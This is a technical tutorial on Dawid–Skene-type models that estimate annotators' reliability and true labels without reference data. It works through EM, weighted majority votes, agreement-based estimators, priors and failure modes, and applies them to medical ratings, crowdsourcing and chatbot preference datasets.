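# Estimating how reliable each annotator is without knowing the true labels

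## What the models estimate and what data they need

People who label the same data often disagree. Two doctors may grade the same patient differently, and two people comparing a pair of chatbot answers may prefer different ones. Whoever collects the labels must decide whom to trust, often without knowing the right answers. A family of statistical models uses the labels alone to jointly estimate the probable right answer for each item and how often each annotator (each person who labels items) gives it. Researchers first used such models on medical judgments, then on labels bought through crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and now on the human preferences used to train language models.

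A model can estimate annotators' reliability and the true labels together because agreement is evidence of accuracy. If annotators label independently and most of them do better than chance, those who often match the others are probably the accurate ones, and the answers that accurate annotators share are probably right. These models fail mostly when one or both of those assumptions are false.

### Clinicians' records and the table of labels

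Doctors make mistakes when they take a patient's history, and there is usually no record of the true answers to check them against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a way to estimate each doctor's error rates without such a record, and much later work starts from their model. They tried it on a small dataset in which, according to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020), a few anaesthetists graded the pre-operative health of 45 patients on a four-point scale. All of them worked from the same standard forms, and one went through the forms three times, weeks apart. Skene then worked with clinicians on a larger study, *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980). They asked ten anaesthetists to judge fitness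 for surgery from data on 200 patients, then estimated each patient's "true" category by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed judgments most probable.

The data form a table with annotators along one side, items along the other and labels in the cells. Most cells are usually empty because having everyone label everything would cost too much, as Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*. In practice, people therefore store the labels as a list with one row per label. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) give three example rows in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*: annotator 1 gave item 1 the label 4, annotator 3 gave item 1 the label 1, and annotator 17 gave item 192 the label 5. The list needs no rows for missing labels, and it can include two labels from the same annotator for the same item.

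The list needs to include items labelled by more than one annotator. Annotators 1 and 3 both labelled item 1, so each one's label is evidence about the other's accuracy. If only annotator 17 labelled item 192, that row provides no evidence about annotator 17's accuracy.

Two annotators are not enough without further assumptions. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* starts from this problem and argues for using three observers. With two annotators and a yes/no question, there are four possible pairs of answers. Their proportions sum to one, so the data provide only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the true proportion of "yes" and two error rates for each annotator. With a third annotator, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns.

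### Majority vote and reference labels

Majority vote is the obvious way to settle a disagreement: take the label that most annotators gave. It is widely used and needs no model. Its weakness is that it counts every vote equally. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, this implicitly assumes that annotators are equally reliable and err independently of one another.

Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case where the majority is probably wrong. Category 1 is the true category of 20% of items and category 2 of the other 80%. Two annotators answer "1" for some item and a third answers "2". The first annotator gives the label 1 to 75% of true 1s, but also to 40% of true 2s. For the second annotator the figures are 65% and 30%. The third gives the label 2 to 80% of true 2s and to only 10% of true 1s. Multiplying how common each category is by the probability of these three answers gives:

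- category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Rescaled to sum to one, these become 0.11 for category 1 and 0.89 for category 2, so category 2 is more probable even though only the third annotator chose it. This is partly because category 1 is rare. But even if the two categories were equally common, category 2 would still have a probability of 0.66, because the third annotator so seldom mistakes a 1 for a 2.

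For a two-choice question, the sum reduces to a weighted vote if each annotator is equally likely to err on either kind of item. If an annotator gives the true label with probability p (their accuracy), each of their votes gets a log-odds weight of ln(p/(1−p)). Someone who guesses has p = 0.5 and a weight of zero. An accuracy of 0.7 gives a weight of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.9 gives 2.20, so one annotator at 0.9 outvotes two at 0.7. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so a vote for an option counts against it.

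All of this requires p. The direct way to get it is to test annotators against reference labels, often called gold labels, which someone has established independently of the annotators under test. These are expensive, and in medicine the definitive test may also put the patient at risk. For *HPSv3* (2025), a project on preferences between images, twenty professional artists labelled 600 pairs of images, and would-be annotators had to match them on at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs. Someone guessing would pass about 0.6% of the time, so the test is a decent filter against people who never look at the images. But the artists themselves reached only 80% "convergence", and annotators may behave differently once they have passed the test. Collecting many cheap labels and modelling their errors can cost less than relying on experts. Passonneau and Carpenter collected up to 25 crowdsourced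 labels per item for less than half the cost of the conventional approach with trained annotators.

### The latent truth, and errors that must not be linked

Without reference labels, the model assumes that each item has one correct but unobserved label, the latent truth, and that the annotators' labels are noisy readings of it. For each item, the model estimates the probability of each possible label. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* refits the 1979 anaesthetists' data and gives patient 3 a probability of 0.61 for category 2 and 0.39 for category 1. For 40 of the 45 patients, one category has a probability close to 1.

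The models estimate a confusion matrix for each annotator, which gives the probability of each label the annotator might choose for each possible true label. In the first anaesthetist's matrix, the probability of grading a true category 1 patient as 1 is 0.86, and the probability of grading the same patient as 2 is 0.10. "Reliability estimate" can mean either the whole matrix or a single number derived from it, such as accuracy. The full matrix is useful because a biased annotator can still be informative. For example, someone who answers "yes" too readily makes many errors, but a "no" from that person is strong evidence that the true label is "no".

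Whether a true label exists depends on the task. Ibrahim and colleagues name medical diagnosis, sentiment and judging art as fields where an objective answer may not exist. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the Dawid–Skene model to preferences between chatbot answers. They present the inferred preference as a statistical summary of conflicting votes, without claiming that it is objectively correct. This interpretation is reasonable, but it doesn't change the calculation, and annotators who disagree with the summary still get lower reliability estimates.

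The other big assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the true label is fixed, one annotator's error carries no information about another's. Two people reading the time off their own watches agree closely because both watches track the real time. But if it is exactly noon and one watch is five minutes fast, that is no reason to expect the other to be fast too. If both owners set their watches that morning by the same wrong station clock, the watches still agree, perhaps more closely than before, but their agreement is no longer evidence that either is right.

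Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, and who err independently, make the same mistake on 4% of items. If one copies the other, they share a mistake on 20% of items and never disagree. The model still treats every copied answer as independent evidence.

### Preference data and the Bradley–Terry model

Chatbot developers collect human preferences by showing an annotator a prompt and two responses and asking which is better, though some projects show four responses. Each two-response comparison is an item with two possible labels, or three if the form allows ties. A set of comparisons used for training is called preference data.

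In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a network that assigns each response a score r. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which psychometricians and market researchers were using decades before chatbots:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

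Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 0.5 chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 0.73 chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 0.88. Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It replaces each score with a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, the response's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under a fixed reference model.

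The plain Bradley–Terry model has no term for which annotator made each choice. When annotators split over a pair, it can only fit the split by moving the two scores closer together, whether the disagreement comes from honest doubt or sabotage. Developers lose more information if they reduce the votes to a single winner before training, because a 3–2 vote then has the same effect as a 5–0 vote. Huang and colleagues start from this complaint.

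### Kinds of bad annotator

| Kind | What the annotator does | Trace in the labels | Innocent case with a similar trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random spammer | Answers by chance without looking at the item | Accuracy near 0.5 on two-choice items | Someone trying hard at a task beyond them |
| Fixed-answer spammer | Gives the same answer, or picks the same side, every time | One label throughout, whatever the truth | Someone with a very strong bias |
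| Inverter | Knows the right answer and gives the opposite | Accuracy far below 0.5 | Someone who misread which end of the scale means "better" |
| Coordinated group | Follows a common plan or source | Several people's errors coincide | People who learned from the same faulty instructions |
| Camouflaged annotator | Answers most items correctly, with malicious intent on the rest | High accuracy | A good annotator who makes a few mistakes |

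Random spammers, fixed-answer spammers and inverters each have a different pattern in their own labels. Members of a coordinated group have no distinctive individual pattern, so only a comparison across annotators can reveal the group. A camouflaged annotator differs from a good one mainly in motive. Spammers and saboteurs also differ in motive, since spammers typically want to be paid for no work and saboteurs want to damage the dataset, but the last column shows that little of this difference is visible in the data. A flag, meaning a decision to treat an annotator as suspect because of the reliability estimate, is based only on labels, so any finding about intent requires other evidence.

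Models of the Dawid–Skene type handle spammers more easily than annotators who consistently invert the labels. Passonneau and Carpenter give the example of a spammer who answers "1" on 90% of items whatever the truth. Each of this annotator's labels is equally probable under either true category, so it cancels out of the calculation. A consistent inverter is as useful as a perfect annotator, because the model can reverse the answers. But if there are too many inverters, the model cannot distinguish the true labels from their opposites. Passonneau and Carpenter saw no sign of adversarial labelling in any dataset they had collected.

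Raw agreement is a poor substitute for this kind of analysis. Two annotators agree perfectly if both always give the wrong answer to a yes/no question. An annotator who always gives the same answer can also score well. Huang and colleagues found that an unweighted vote favours response A in 59.5% of comparisons in MultiPref, a public preference dataset, so an annotator who always chose A would match the vote about 60% of the time without reading the responses.

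### What a dataset must contain

A dataset needs a consistent identifier for each annotator so that the model can link error rates to individuals. It also needs labels from several annotators on at least a good share of the items. Each annotator must have labelled many items, because the model uses that person's labels to estimate every free number in their confusion matrix. The matrix has two such numbers for a two-choice question and six if ties are also allowed.

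Few public preference datasets meet all these conditions. The table draws on three sources: Huang and colleagues; *ResponseRank* (2025), a reward-modelling paper that uses MultiPref; and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which compares three datasets. HH is Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" data, and Community Alignment is the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected at Meta.

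| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Labels traceable to a person? | Annotators per item | Comparisons per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 227 | Yes | 4 | About 184 on average |
| HelpSteer2, disagreement set | 11,824 | Not identified | No | Several | Unknown |
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | No | 1 | Unknown |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | Yes | 1 | Median 19 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | Yes | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Median 67 |

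MultiPref fits these requirements best. Each comparison has two labels from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers, so it is also possible to check whether the experts are estimated to be more reliable. With 10,461 comparisons and 227 annotators, the average is 184 labels per annotator, but some labelled very little, and Huang and colleagues found the reliability estimates for those people unstable.

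In PRISM, annotator identifiers alone do not help, because each prompt has only one annotator and so no two annotators' choices overlap. Community Alignment has overlap, but only on prompts that the researchers wrote in advance, because annotators supplied the rest themselves. Zhang and colleagues call it the first preference dataset in which several annotators answer the same prompt, but that seems inconsistent with MultiPref, which has four labels per comparison.

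HelpSteer2 has repeated labels but no annotator identifiers, the reverse of PRISM. Huang and colleagues worked around this by treating each label's position in the record (first, second, third and so on) as if it were a person. They acknowledge that these stand-ins do not recover anyone's identity. If different people filled the third position on different items, a reliability estimate for "annotator 3" describes a mixture of people and can't be used to flag an individual.

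Preference datasets still commonly have only one label per comparison. *ResponseRank* keeps one of MultiPref's four labels at random to imitate typical RLHF data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had to discard most of one dataset to keep only comparisons with at least two labels, and for another it used votes from reward models in place of people. The shortage is partly due to what developers publish. A developer that pays its annotators can record who they are and order repeat labels at any time, while outside researchers have only the data the developer releases.

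## Fitting the Dawid–Skene model

Fitting the Dawid–Skene model means finding the confusion matrices, and the share of items in each category, that make the collected labels most probable. Because the true labels are unknown, the usual algorithm alternates between inferring probable true labels from the current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those labels. For two-choice questions with symmetric errors, a shortcut uses only how often each pair of annotators agrees. This shortcut also makes it easier to see what the collected labels can and can't determine.

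### The model and its likelihood

Suppose J annotators sort I items into K categories. The model needs four symbols:

- z_i is the true category of item i, which nobody observes.
- y_ij is the label that annotator j gave to item i.
- π_k is the proportion of items whose true category is k.
- θ_j(k, l) is the probability that annotator j gives the label l to an item of true category k. For one annotator these K × K numbers form the confusion matrix, and each row sums to one.

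The model describes how a table of labels is generated. It first draws each item's true category, choosing category k with probability π_k. Then, for each annotator who labels the item, it draws a label from the row of that annotator's matrix for the true category. All the draws are independent, and an annotator's matrix is the same for every item, so no item is harder than any other in its category.

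If item i were known to be in category k, the probability of its labels would be the product of θ_j(k, y_ij) over the annotators who labelled it. Since the category is unknown, the likelihood adds up this product over all the categories, weighted by how common each one is, and then multiplies across items:

L(π, θ) = ∏_i Σ_k π_k ∏_j θ_j(k, y_ij)

A missing label adds no factor to the likelihood, and a repeat label from the same annotator adds another one. Ignoring missing labels is harmless only if annotators' choices about which items to skip don't depend on the true answer. With J annotators and K options, the model has J·K·(K−1) + K − 1 free parameters. For MultiPref's 227 annotators, that is 455 parameters with two options, or 1,364 if ties count as a third option.

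### Expectation–maximization

If the true labels were known, we could fit the model by counting, for example, how many of the items that are really 1s an annotator labeled as 2s, and dividing by the number of real 1s they labeled. Dawid and Skene used the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, which does the same counting with probabilities in place of the missing labels.

The E-step takes the current π and θ and computes q_i(k), the probability that item i is in category k:

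q_i(k) = π_k ∏_j θ_j(k, y_ij) / Σ_m π_m ∏_j θ_j(m, y_ij)

The M-step treats these probabilities as fractional items and counts:

π_k = (1/I) Σ_i q_i(k)

θ_j(k, l) = (sum of q_i(k) over items that j labelled l) / (sum of q_i(k) over all items that j labelled)

An item with probability 0.7 for category 1 and 0.3 for category 2 counts as 0.7 of an item in the first row of the matrix and 0.3 of an item in the second. The two steps repeat until the likelihood stops rising. Each item is then labeled with the category that has the largest probability q_i(k).

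No round can lower the likelihood, and Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure". Ibrahim and colleagues note that the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of items and annotators, so it can handle large datasets. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* documents a ready-made Python version.

### How two choices reduce to a weighted vote

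Suppose the options are A and B, and annotator j gives the true label with probability p_j whichever option is right. An annotator who voted A then contributes a factor of p_j to the product for A and 1 − p_j to the product for B. A vote for B does the reverse. Dividing one product by the other and taking logarithms turns the E-step into a sum:

ln(q(A)/q(B)) = ln(π_A/π_B) + (sum of w_j over votes for A) − (sum of w_j over votes for B)

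where w_j = ln(p_j/(1−p_j)) is the log-odds weight. If the two options are equally common, the first term is zero and only the vote is left.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that no rule makes fewer mistakes than a suitably weighted majority vote when errors are independent, the options are equally common and the accuracies are known. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, extend the proof to annotators who skip items at random. The guarantee does not hold when the accuracies are estimated, and Berend and Kontorovich point out that no rule is then best for every possible set of true accuracies.

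If three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the two weaker ones have a combined weight of 2.23, against 2.20 for the best one. They narrowly outvote the best one when they agree, so the weighted vote always picks the same answer as a simple majority. The probability that this answer is correct depends on who disagrees with it. It is 0.94 if only the third annotator disagrees, but 0.51 if only the first does.

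### Accuracy from agreement alone

With symmetric errors, it is possible to estimate the accuracies of three annotators without any iteration. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate at which i and j agree is

a_ij = p_i·p_j + (1−p_i)(1−p_j)

Let s = 2p − 1, which puts accuracy on a scale where guessing is 0, perfection is 1 and perfect inversion is −1. Let c_ij = 2a_ij − 1, which does the same for agreement. Substituting and simplifying gives c_ij = s_i·s_j. There is one such equation for each pair, and together they give

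s_1² = c_12·c_13/c_23

because s_2 and s_3 cancel. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then:

- c_12 = 0.48, c_13 = 0.32 and c_23 = 0.24
- s_1² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so s_1 = 0.8 and p_1 = 0.9
- s_2² = 0.48 × 0.24/0.32 = 0.36, so s_2 = 0.6 and p_2 = 0.8
- s_3² = 0.32 × 0.24/0.48 = 0.16, so s_3 = 0.4 and p_3 = 0.7

The options don't have to be equally common, because with symmetric errors two annotators agree equally often on both kinds of item. But their errors must be independent. If annotator 1 copied annotator 2, c_12 would be 1 and both would appear perfect.

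Bonald and Combes turn the identity into an estimator for any number of annotators. To estimate each annotator's reliability, they use the pair of other annotators whose agreement is furthest from chance, because dividing by a c close to zero would magnify the noise. The estimator needs only running counts of how often each pair agrees, so a platform can update the estimates as labels arrive.

### Why three annotators, and why reversed labels fit equally well

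Two annotators are too few even when errors are symmetric. They provide only one equation, s_1·s_2 = 0.48. Accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 satisfy it, but so do 1.0 and 0.74, or about 0.85 for both, so the accuracies are not identifiable. A third annotator adds two equations and only one unknown, but must know something about the task. If the third annotator guesses at random, s_3 = 0, so c_13 and c_23 are both zero and the formula for s_1² becomes 0/0.

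*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) fits the model with only two annotators, both language models that classify code comments. The researchers start EM from estimates based on 400 human reference labels and add a prior that favours correct answers. This gives a definite result, but the two sets of labels are no more informative than before, so the estimated error rates must depend heavily on the reference labels and the prior.

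Adding more annotators does not close the second gap in what the data can determine. Changing the sign of every s leaves every agreement rate unchanged, since (−s_1)(−s_2) = s_1·s_2. In the example, accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 fit exactly as well as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 if every true label is swapped too. Relabelling the true categories and reordering the rows of every matrix to match also leaves the full likelihood unchanged. With K categories, there are K! such relabellings.

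Choosing between the two versions requires an assumption. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, assume that every annotator beats chance. Bonald and Combes make a weaker assumption, that at least three annotators are informative and the s values have a positive sum. This still makes it possible to recognise an inverter. If the third annotator's accuracy is 0.3 instead of 0.7, c_13 and c_23 become negative, and the sum rule gives the first two annotators a positive s and the third a negative one.

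This assumption depends on the sum of the s values, so its usual summary, "most annotators beat chance", is slightly too weak. With three honest annotators who are right 60% of the time and two inverters who are right 10% of the time, most of the group beats chance, but the s values are 0.2 three times and −0.8 twice, for a total of −1. The sum rule then picks the reversed solution, which gives the inverters an accuracy of 0.9 and the honest annotators 0.4. Majority vote doesn't protect against the inverters here, because when both give the wrong answer, a single honest mistake makes the majority wrong. A few skilled inverters can therefore outweigh a larger number of mediocre honest annotators, which is a serious weakness where sabotage is a concern.

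### A round of EM on ten items

Suppose three annotators label ten items. EM needs somewhere to start, and the simplest place is the majority vote.

| Items | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A | A | A | A |
| 4–6 | A | B | A | A |
| 7–9 | B | B | A | B |
| 10 | A | B | B | B |

To keep the arithmetic short, we assume symmetric errors and fix π_A and π_B at 0.5. The M-step then sets each annotator's accuracy to the average probability that their labels are right. If we treat the majority label as the truth, annotator 1 is right on nine of the ten items and the other two on seven each, so the starting accuracies are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7.

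The E-step uses these to compute how probable each majority answer is. For items 1–3, the odds on A are 9 × 2.33 × 2.33 = 49 to 1, a probability of 0.98. For items 4–9, annotators 2 and 3 cancel out, which leaves annotator 1's odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. On item 10, only annotator 1 chose A, but that annotator's weight of 2.20 exceeds the other two's combined 1.69, so A has a probability of 0.62 despite being the minority answer.

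The next M-step averages the new probabilities:

- annotator 1: (3 × 0.98 + 6 × 0.90 + 0.62)/10 = 0.90
- annotators 2 and 3: (3 × 0.98 + 3 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.90 + 0.38)/10 = 0.63

The estimated accuracies of annotators 2 and 3 have fallen, partly because of item 10, so annotator 1's vote counts for relatively more in the next round. This trend continues until, after about fifty rounds, annotator 1's estimated accuracy passes 0.99. It approaches 1, while the other two approach 0.6. The model's inferred labels then match annotator 1's on all ten items.

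Ten items are too few to justify that conclusion, as the agreement formula shows. Annotators 2 and 3 agree on only four items, so c_23 = −0.2, while c_12 and c_13 are both 0.2. This makes s_1² equal to −0.2, which is impossible. No set of accuracies reproduces these agreement rates, so the EM estimate ends up on the boundary of the allowed range.

### Where to start

On the same ten items, EM can reach different solutions depending on where it starts. If it starts from accuracies of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3 for annotators 1, 2 and 3, it ends at 0.6, 1.0 and 0.4. A third start gives annotator 3 an accuracy of 1.0. All three solutions have the same likelihood, and each has a counterpart with the two labels swapped. Only the solution from the first start puts every annotator above chance.

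In larger datasets, the local maxima of the likelihood usually differ in height, and EM may converge to a lower one if it starts nearby. The simplest precaution is to run EM from several starting points and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. This helps avoid lower maxima but doesn't prevent reversal, because reversed solutions have the same likelihood.

Majority vote usually supplies the starting values. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) includes a theoretical guarantee for it under the Dawid–Skene model and describes it as requiring less computation than spectral methods, which extract starting values from matrices of co-occurring labels. The paper also studies an algorithm related to EM that gives each item its single most probable label instead of a set of probabilities. This gives a worse result in the ten-item example, where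 item 10 becomes a definite A after one round and annotator 1 immediately reaches a perfect score.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, proposed a start that doesn't depend on the majority being right item by item. It generalises the three-annotator formula to full confusion matrices:

1. Split the annotators at random into three groups and average the labels within each group, so that the groups act like three annotators.
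2. Count how often each combination of labels occurs across two groups and across all three, then factor these tables mathematically to recover each group's average confusion matrix.
3. Decide which row belongs to which true category by assuming that, within each group, the right label is on average more common than any particular wrong one.
4. Estimate each individual's matrix by comparing that person's labels with the average labels of another group.

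EM then refines the result. The paper proves that, with enough annotators and items and under some conditions on the annotators' quality, one round of EM reaches nearly the best accuracy any method could achieve. Step 3 relies on the earlier assumption that annotators beat chance.

The practical benefit was small. The table gives the percentage of inferred labels that were wrong on five real datasets.

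| Dataset | Majority vote alone | EM from majority vote | EM from the spectral start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (39 annotators) | 24.07 | 11.11 | 10.09 |
| Textual entailment (164) | 10.31 | 7.12 | 7.12 |
| Document quality (762) | 34.86 | 30.02 | 29.80 |
| Dog breeds (52) | 19.58 | 16.66 | 16.89 |
| Web search relevance (177) | 26.93 | 15.74 | 15.86 |

The choice of starting point had almost no effect on these tasks, although modelling the annotators made a large difference on some of them. On simulated data, the two starts also gave nearly the same result, though the spectral start took fewer rounds. But each simulated annotator's chance of being right was drawn from between 0.3 and 0.9, with an average of 0.6, so majority vote was already fairly reliable. A spectral start is more worthwhile when there are many spammers and few good annotators, because majority vote can then be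 close to guessing. For most datasets, it seems sufficient to start from majority vote and check the result against a few other starts.

### Priors and Bayesian versions

A smoothing prior stops a handful of labels from producing extreme estimates. The standard choice is a Dirichlet distribution on each row of the confusion matrix, with a parameter β_kl for each cell. Let n_j(k, l) be the fractional count from the M-step. Finding the most probable values under the prior, instead of the maximum-likelihood values, changes the M-step to

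θ_j(k, l) = (n_j(k, l) + β_kl − 1) / Σ_m (n_j(k, m) + β_km − 1)

When every β equals 1, this is ordinary EM. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the guide to the statistical programming language Stan, confirms that this setting reproduces Dawid and Skene's answer. When a β is below 1, the formula subtracts from the count, which can cause problems in nearly empty cells. The R package rater, introduced in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, prints a warning in that case.

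Published default priors differ a good deal. People often read a Dirichlet prior as a set of imaginary labels, where the β values in a row add up to the number of labels and the diagonal's share of that total is the assumed accuracy. *BayesPath* (2026) is a system for reading pathology slides that treats an AI model's repeated views of a slide as votes. For two categories, the priors compare as follows.

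| Source | β for the right label | β for the wrong label | Assumed accuracy | Imaginary labels per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.60 | 8 |
| Stan | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 6 |
| *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* | 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.5 |
| *BayesPath* | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 3 |

The first three also help prevent reversal, because they make it more probable from the outset that annotators are right. The *BayesPath* prior only smooths the estimates, and the system relies on a separate initial belief about each slide's diagnosis to prevent reversal.

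If we apply the first prior to each accuracy in the ten-item example and start again from majority vote, annotator 1's estimated accuracy settles at 0.68 instead of 1, and the other two annotators' at 0.62. Item 10 goes back to the majority's answer, B, with a probability of 0.55. These estimates are more believable, but the prior influences them nearly as much as the data do. An annotator with only ten labels will get an estimate close to whatever the analyst assumed, which matters if the estimate is used to judge that person.

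Bayesian versions compute a whole distribution for every unknown, usually by simulation, drawing thousands of plausible sets of parameters. One approach, Gibbs sampling, alternates between drawing true labels given the matrices and drawing matrices given the labels, so it resembles EM with random draws. Stan cannot sample discrete quantities such as true labels, so its version sums over their possible values, as in the likelihood above. According to Stan's guide, this converges faster than Gibbs sampling.

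Reversal can also spoil a simulation if one run settles on accurate annotators and another on inaccurate ones, because averaging the two gives accuracies near 0.5 that describe neither. *Working Dawid-Skene example with simulation*, a Stan forum post with complete code, avoids this by starting every run with 0.8 on the diagonals of the matrices. Its author warns that the fit otherwise switches between the two solutions.

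A hierarchical version replaces the fixed prior with one learned from all the annotators. This pulls the estimated matrix of an annotator with few labels towards the group's typical matrix, but has little effect on the estimate for an annotator with many. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* cites simulations and examples in which the hierarchical version generally predicted better than the original model. It is a sensible default when the number of labels per annotator varies widely.

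### Getting an interval as well as an estimate

EM does not itself produce confidence intervals for an annotator's error rate. Joglekar and colleagues argue that they are needed, using the example of one annotator who gets one of three items wrong and another who gets ten of thirty wrong. Both have an estimated error rate of one third, but the first may just have been unlucky, and dismissing good annotators harms an employer's reputation.

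Their method for three annotators starts from the agreement formula. The observed agreement rates vary by chance, and the formula passes that variation on to the accuracy. To a good approximation, the variance of the estimated accuracy is

Σ_a Σ_b d_a·d_b·Cov(a, b)

where a and b each run over the three agreement rates, and d_a is how much the estimated accuracy changes per unit change in rate a. The covariances matter because the rates are linked. If annotators 1 and 2 agree on an item, both are probably right, and so annotator 3 is more likely to agree with them. For n items, the variance of a_12 is a_12(1−a_12)/n, and the covariance of a_12 and a_13 is p_1(1−p_1)(2a_23−1)/n.

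In the earlier example, the values of d for annotator 1 are 0.83 for a_12, 1.25 for a_13 and −1.67 for a_23. The rate a_23 has the largest effect on annotator 1's estimate, even though it doesn't involve annotator 1, because it is the smallest of the three rates and the formula divides by it. If the agreement rates came from 400 items, the standard error of p_1 = 0.9 would be 0.039, for a 95% interval from 0.82 to 0.98. With 100 items, the same formula gives an upper limit above 1, a sign that the approximation is becoming unreliable.

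Joglekar and colleagues extend the method to larger groups, missing labels and more than two categories. A Bayesian fit also gives an interval for every entry of every matrix, the range that contains 95% of the simulated values. These intervals can't go outside 0 and 1. Another common option is to resample the items with replacement many times and refit the model each time, which requires checking that no refit is reversed. All these intervals reflect only the uncertainty from limited data. If the annotators' errors are linked, a narrow interval can miss the true value.

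### Faults that show in the output

Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 are the most common fault. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* points out that EM often produces them, and that some appear in Dawid and Skene's original paper. Because the weights are logarithmic, an annotator with an accuracy of 1 has infinite weight and decides every item whatever the others vote. If two such annotators disagree, the calculation has no answer. Setting a minimum value gives only limited protection, and a prior works better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues raise any entry of a starting matrix below 0.000001 to that value, but an annotator whose chance of error is one in a million still has a weight of 13.8, enough to outvote six people with an accuracy of 0.9. For annotators with very few test items, Berend and Kontorovich also analyse a cruder weight, p − 0.5, which can never exceed 0.5.

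Several other faults are visible without any reference labels:

| What the output shows | Probable cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| An accuracy or matrix entry at exactly 0 or 1 | Too few labels in that row | Add a smoothing prior |
| Most annotators below chance, or categories that look swapped | A reversed solution | Start with large diagonals, and check a few items by hand |
| Different starts give different answers | Several peaks in the likelihood | Keep the highest, and distrust estimates that change between nearly equal ones |
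| The agreement formula gives an s² below 0 or above 1 | Too few shared items, or linked errors | Use more items, or other pairs of annotators |
| Estimates barely differ from the prior | Too few labels for that annotator | Report the interval, or collect more labels |
| Odd values in the row for a rare category | Few items of that kind | Use one accuracy per annotator, or pool across annotators |

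Label probabilities that are nearly all close to 0 or 1 are harder to interpret. The model should produce them when many good annotators label each item, but it also produces them when annotators find the same items hard and so make the same mistakes. In that second case, according to the Stan forum post, the model is more certain than it should be. A small set of reference labels can distinguish the two cases. If the probabilities are accurate, roughly one in twenty of the inferred labels with a probability of about 0.95 should be wrong.

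## Choosing how the model represents spammers and saboteurs

An analyst can find only the kinds of bad annotator that the model's parameters can describe. The full confusion matrix of the Dawid–Skene model can describe a random spammer, a fixed-answer spammer or an inverter, but it needs K(K−1) parameters per annotator for K classes. Other models use fewer parameters, and so need fewer labels, because they rule out some kinds of annotator. They usually leave out the inverter, which matters mainly when the analyst is worried about sabotage rather than laziness.

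### Perfect annotators and guessers

The most extreme assumption is that every annotator is either perfect or useless. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, call this the spammer–hammer model. Each question has two options, and each annotator has probability q of being a "hammer", who always gives the true label. Everyone else is a "spammer", which here means only someone who answers at random.

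Real annotators don't fit this description, and assuming they do can lead to serious errors. Karger and colleagues discuss a scheme that gives the same batch of items to one new annotator after another until two agree on every item, then accepts their answers. Two guessers have about a one in a million chance of agreeing on 20 items, so the scheme works very well if hammers exist. If every annotator makes some mistakes, even two honest ones seldom agree on a long batch, and the error rate approaches that of guessing as batches grow.

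Their main algorithm is more forgiving. Code the two options as +1 and −1, and let A_ij be annotator j's answer on item i. The algorithm repeatedly updates two sets of numbers:

x_{i→j} = Σ A_ij′ · y_{j′→i}, summed over everyone except j who labelled item i

y_{j→i} = Σ A_i′j · x_{i′→j}, summed over every item except i that j labelled

Here x is the evidence that the true label of item i is +1, and y measures how well annotator j's answers match the evidence on other items. Both sums leave out A_ij, so an answer is never used to judge its own accuracy. The y values start as random numbers around 1, which makes the first round roughly a majority vote. After the last round, the algorithm adds up A_ij · y_{j→i} over everyone who labelled item i and takes the sign of the total as the inferred label.

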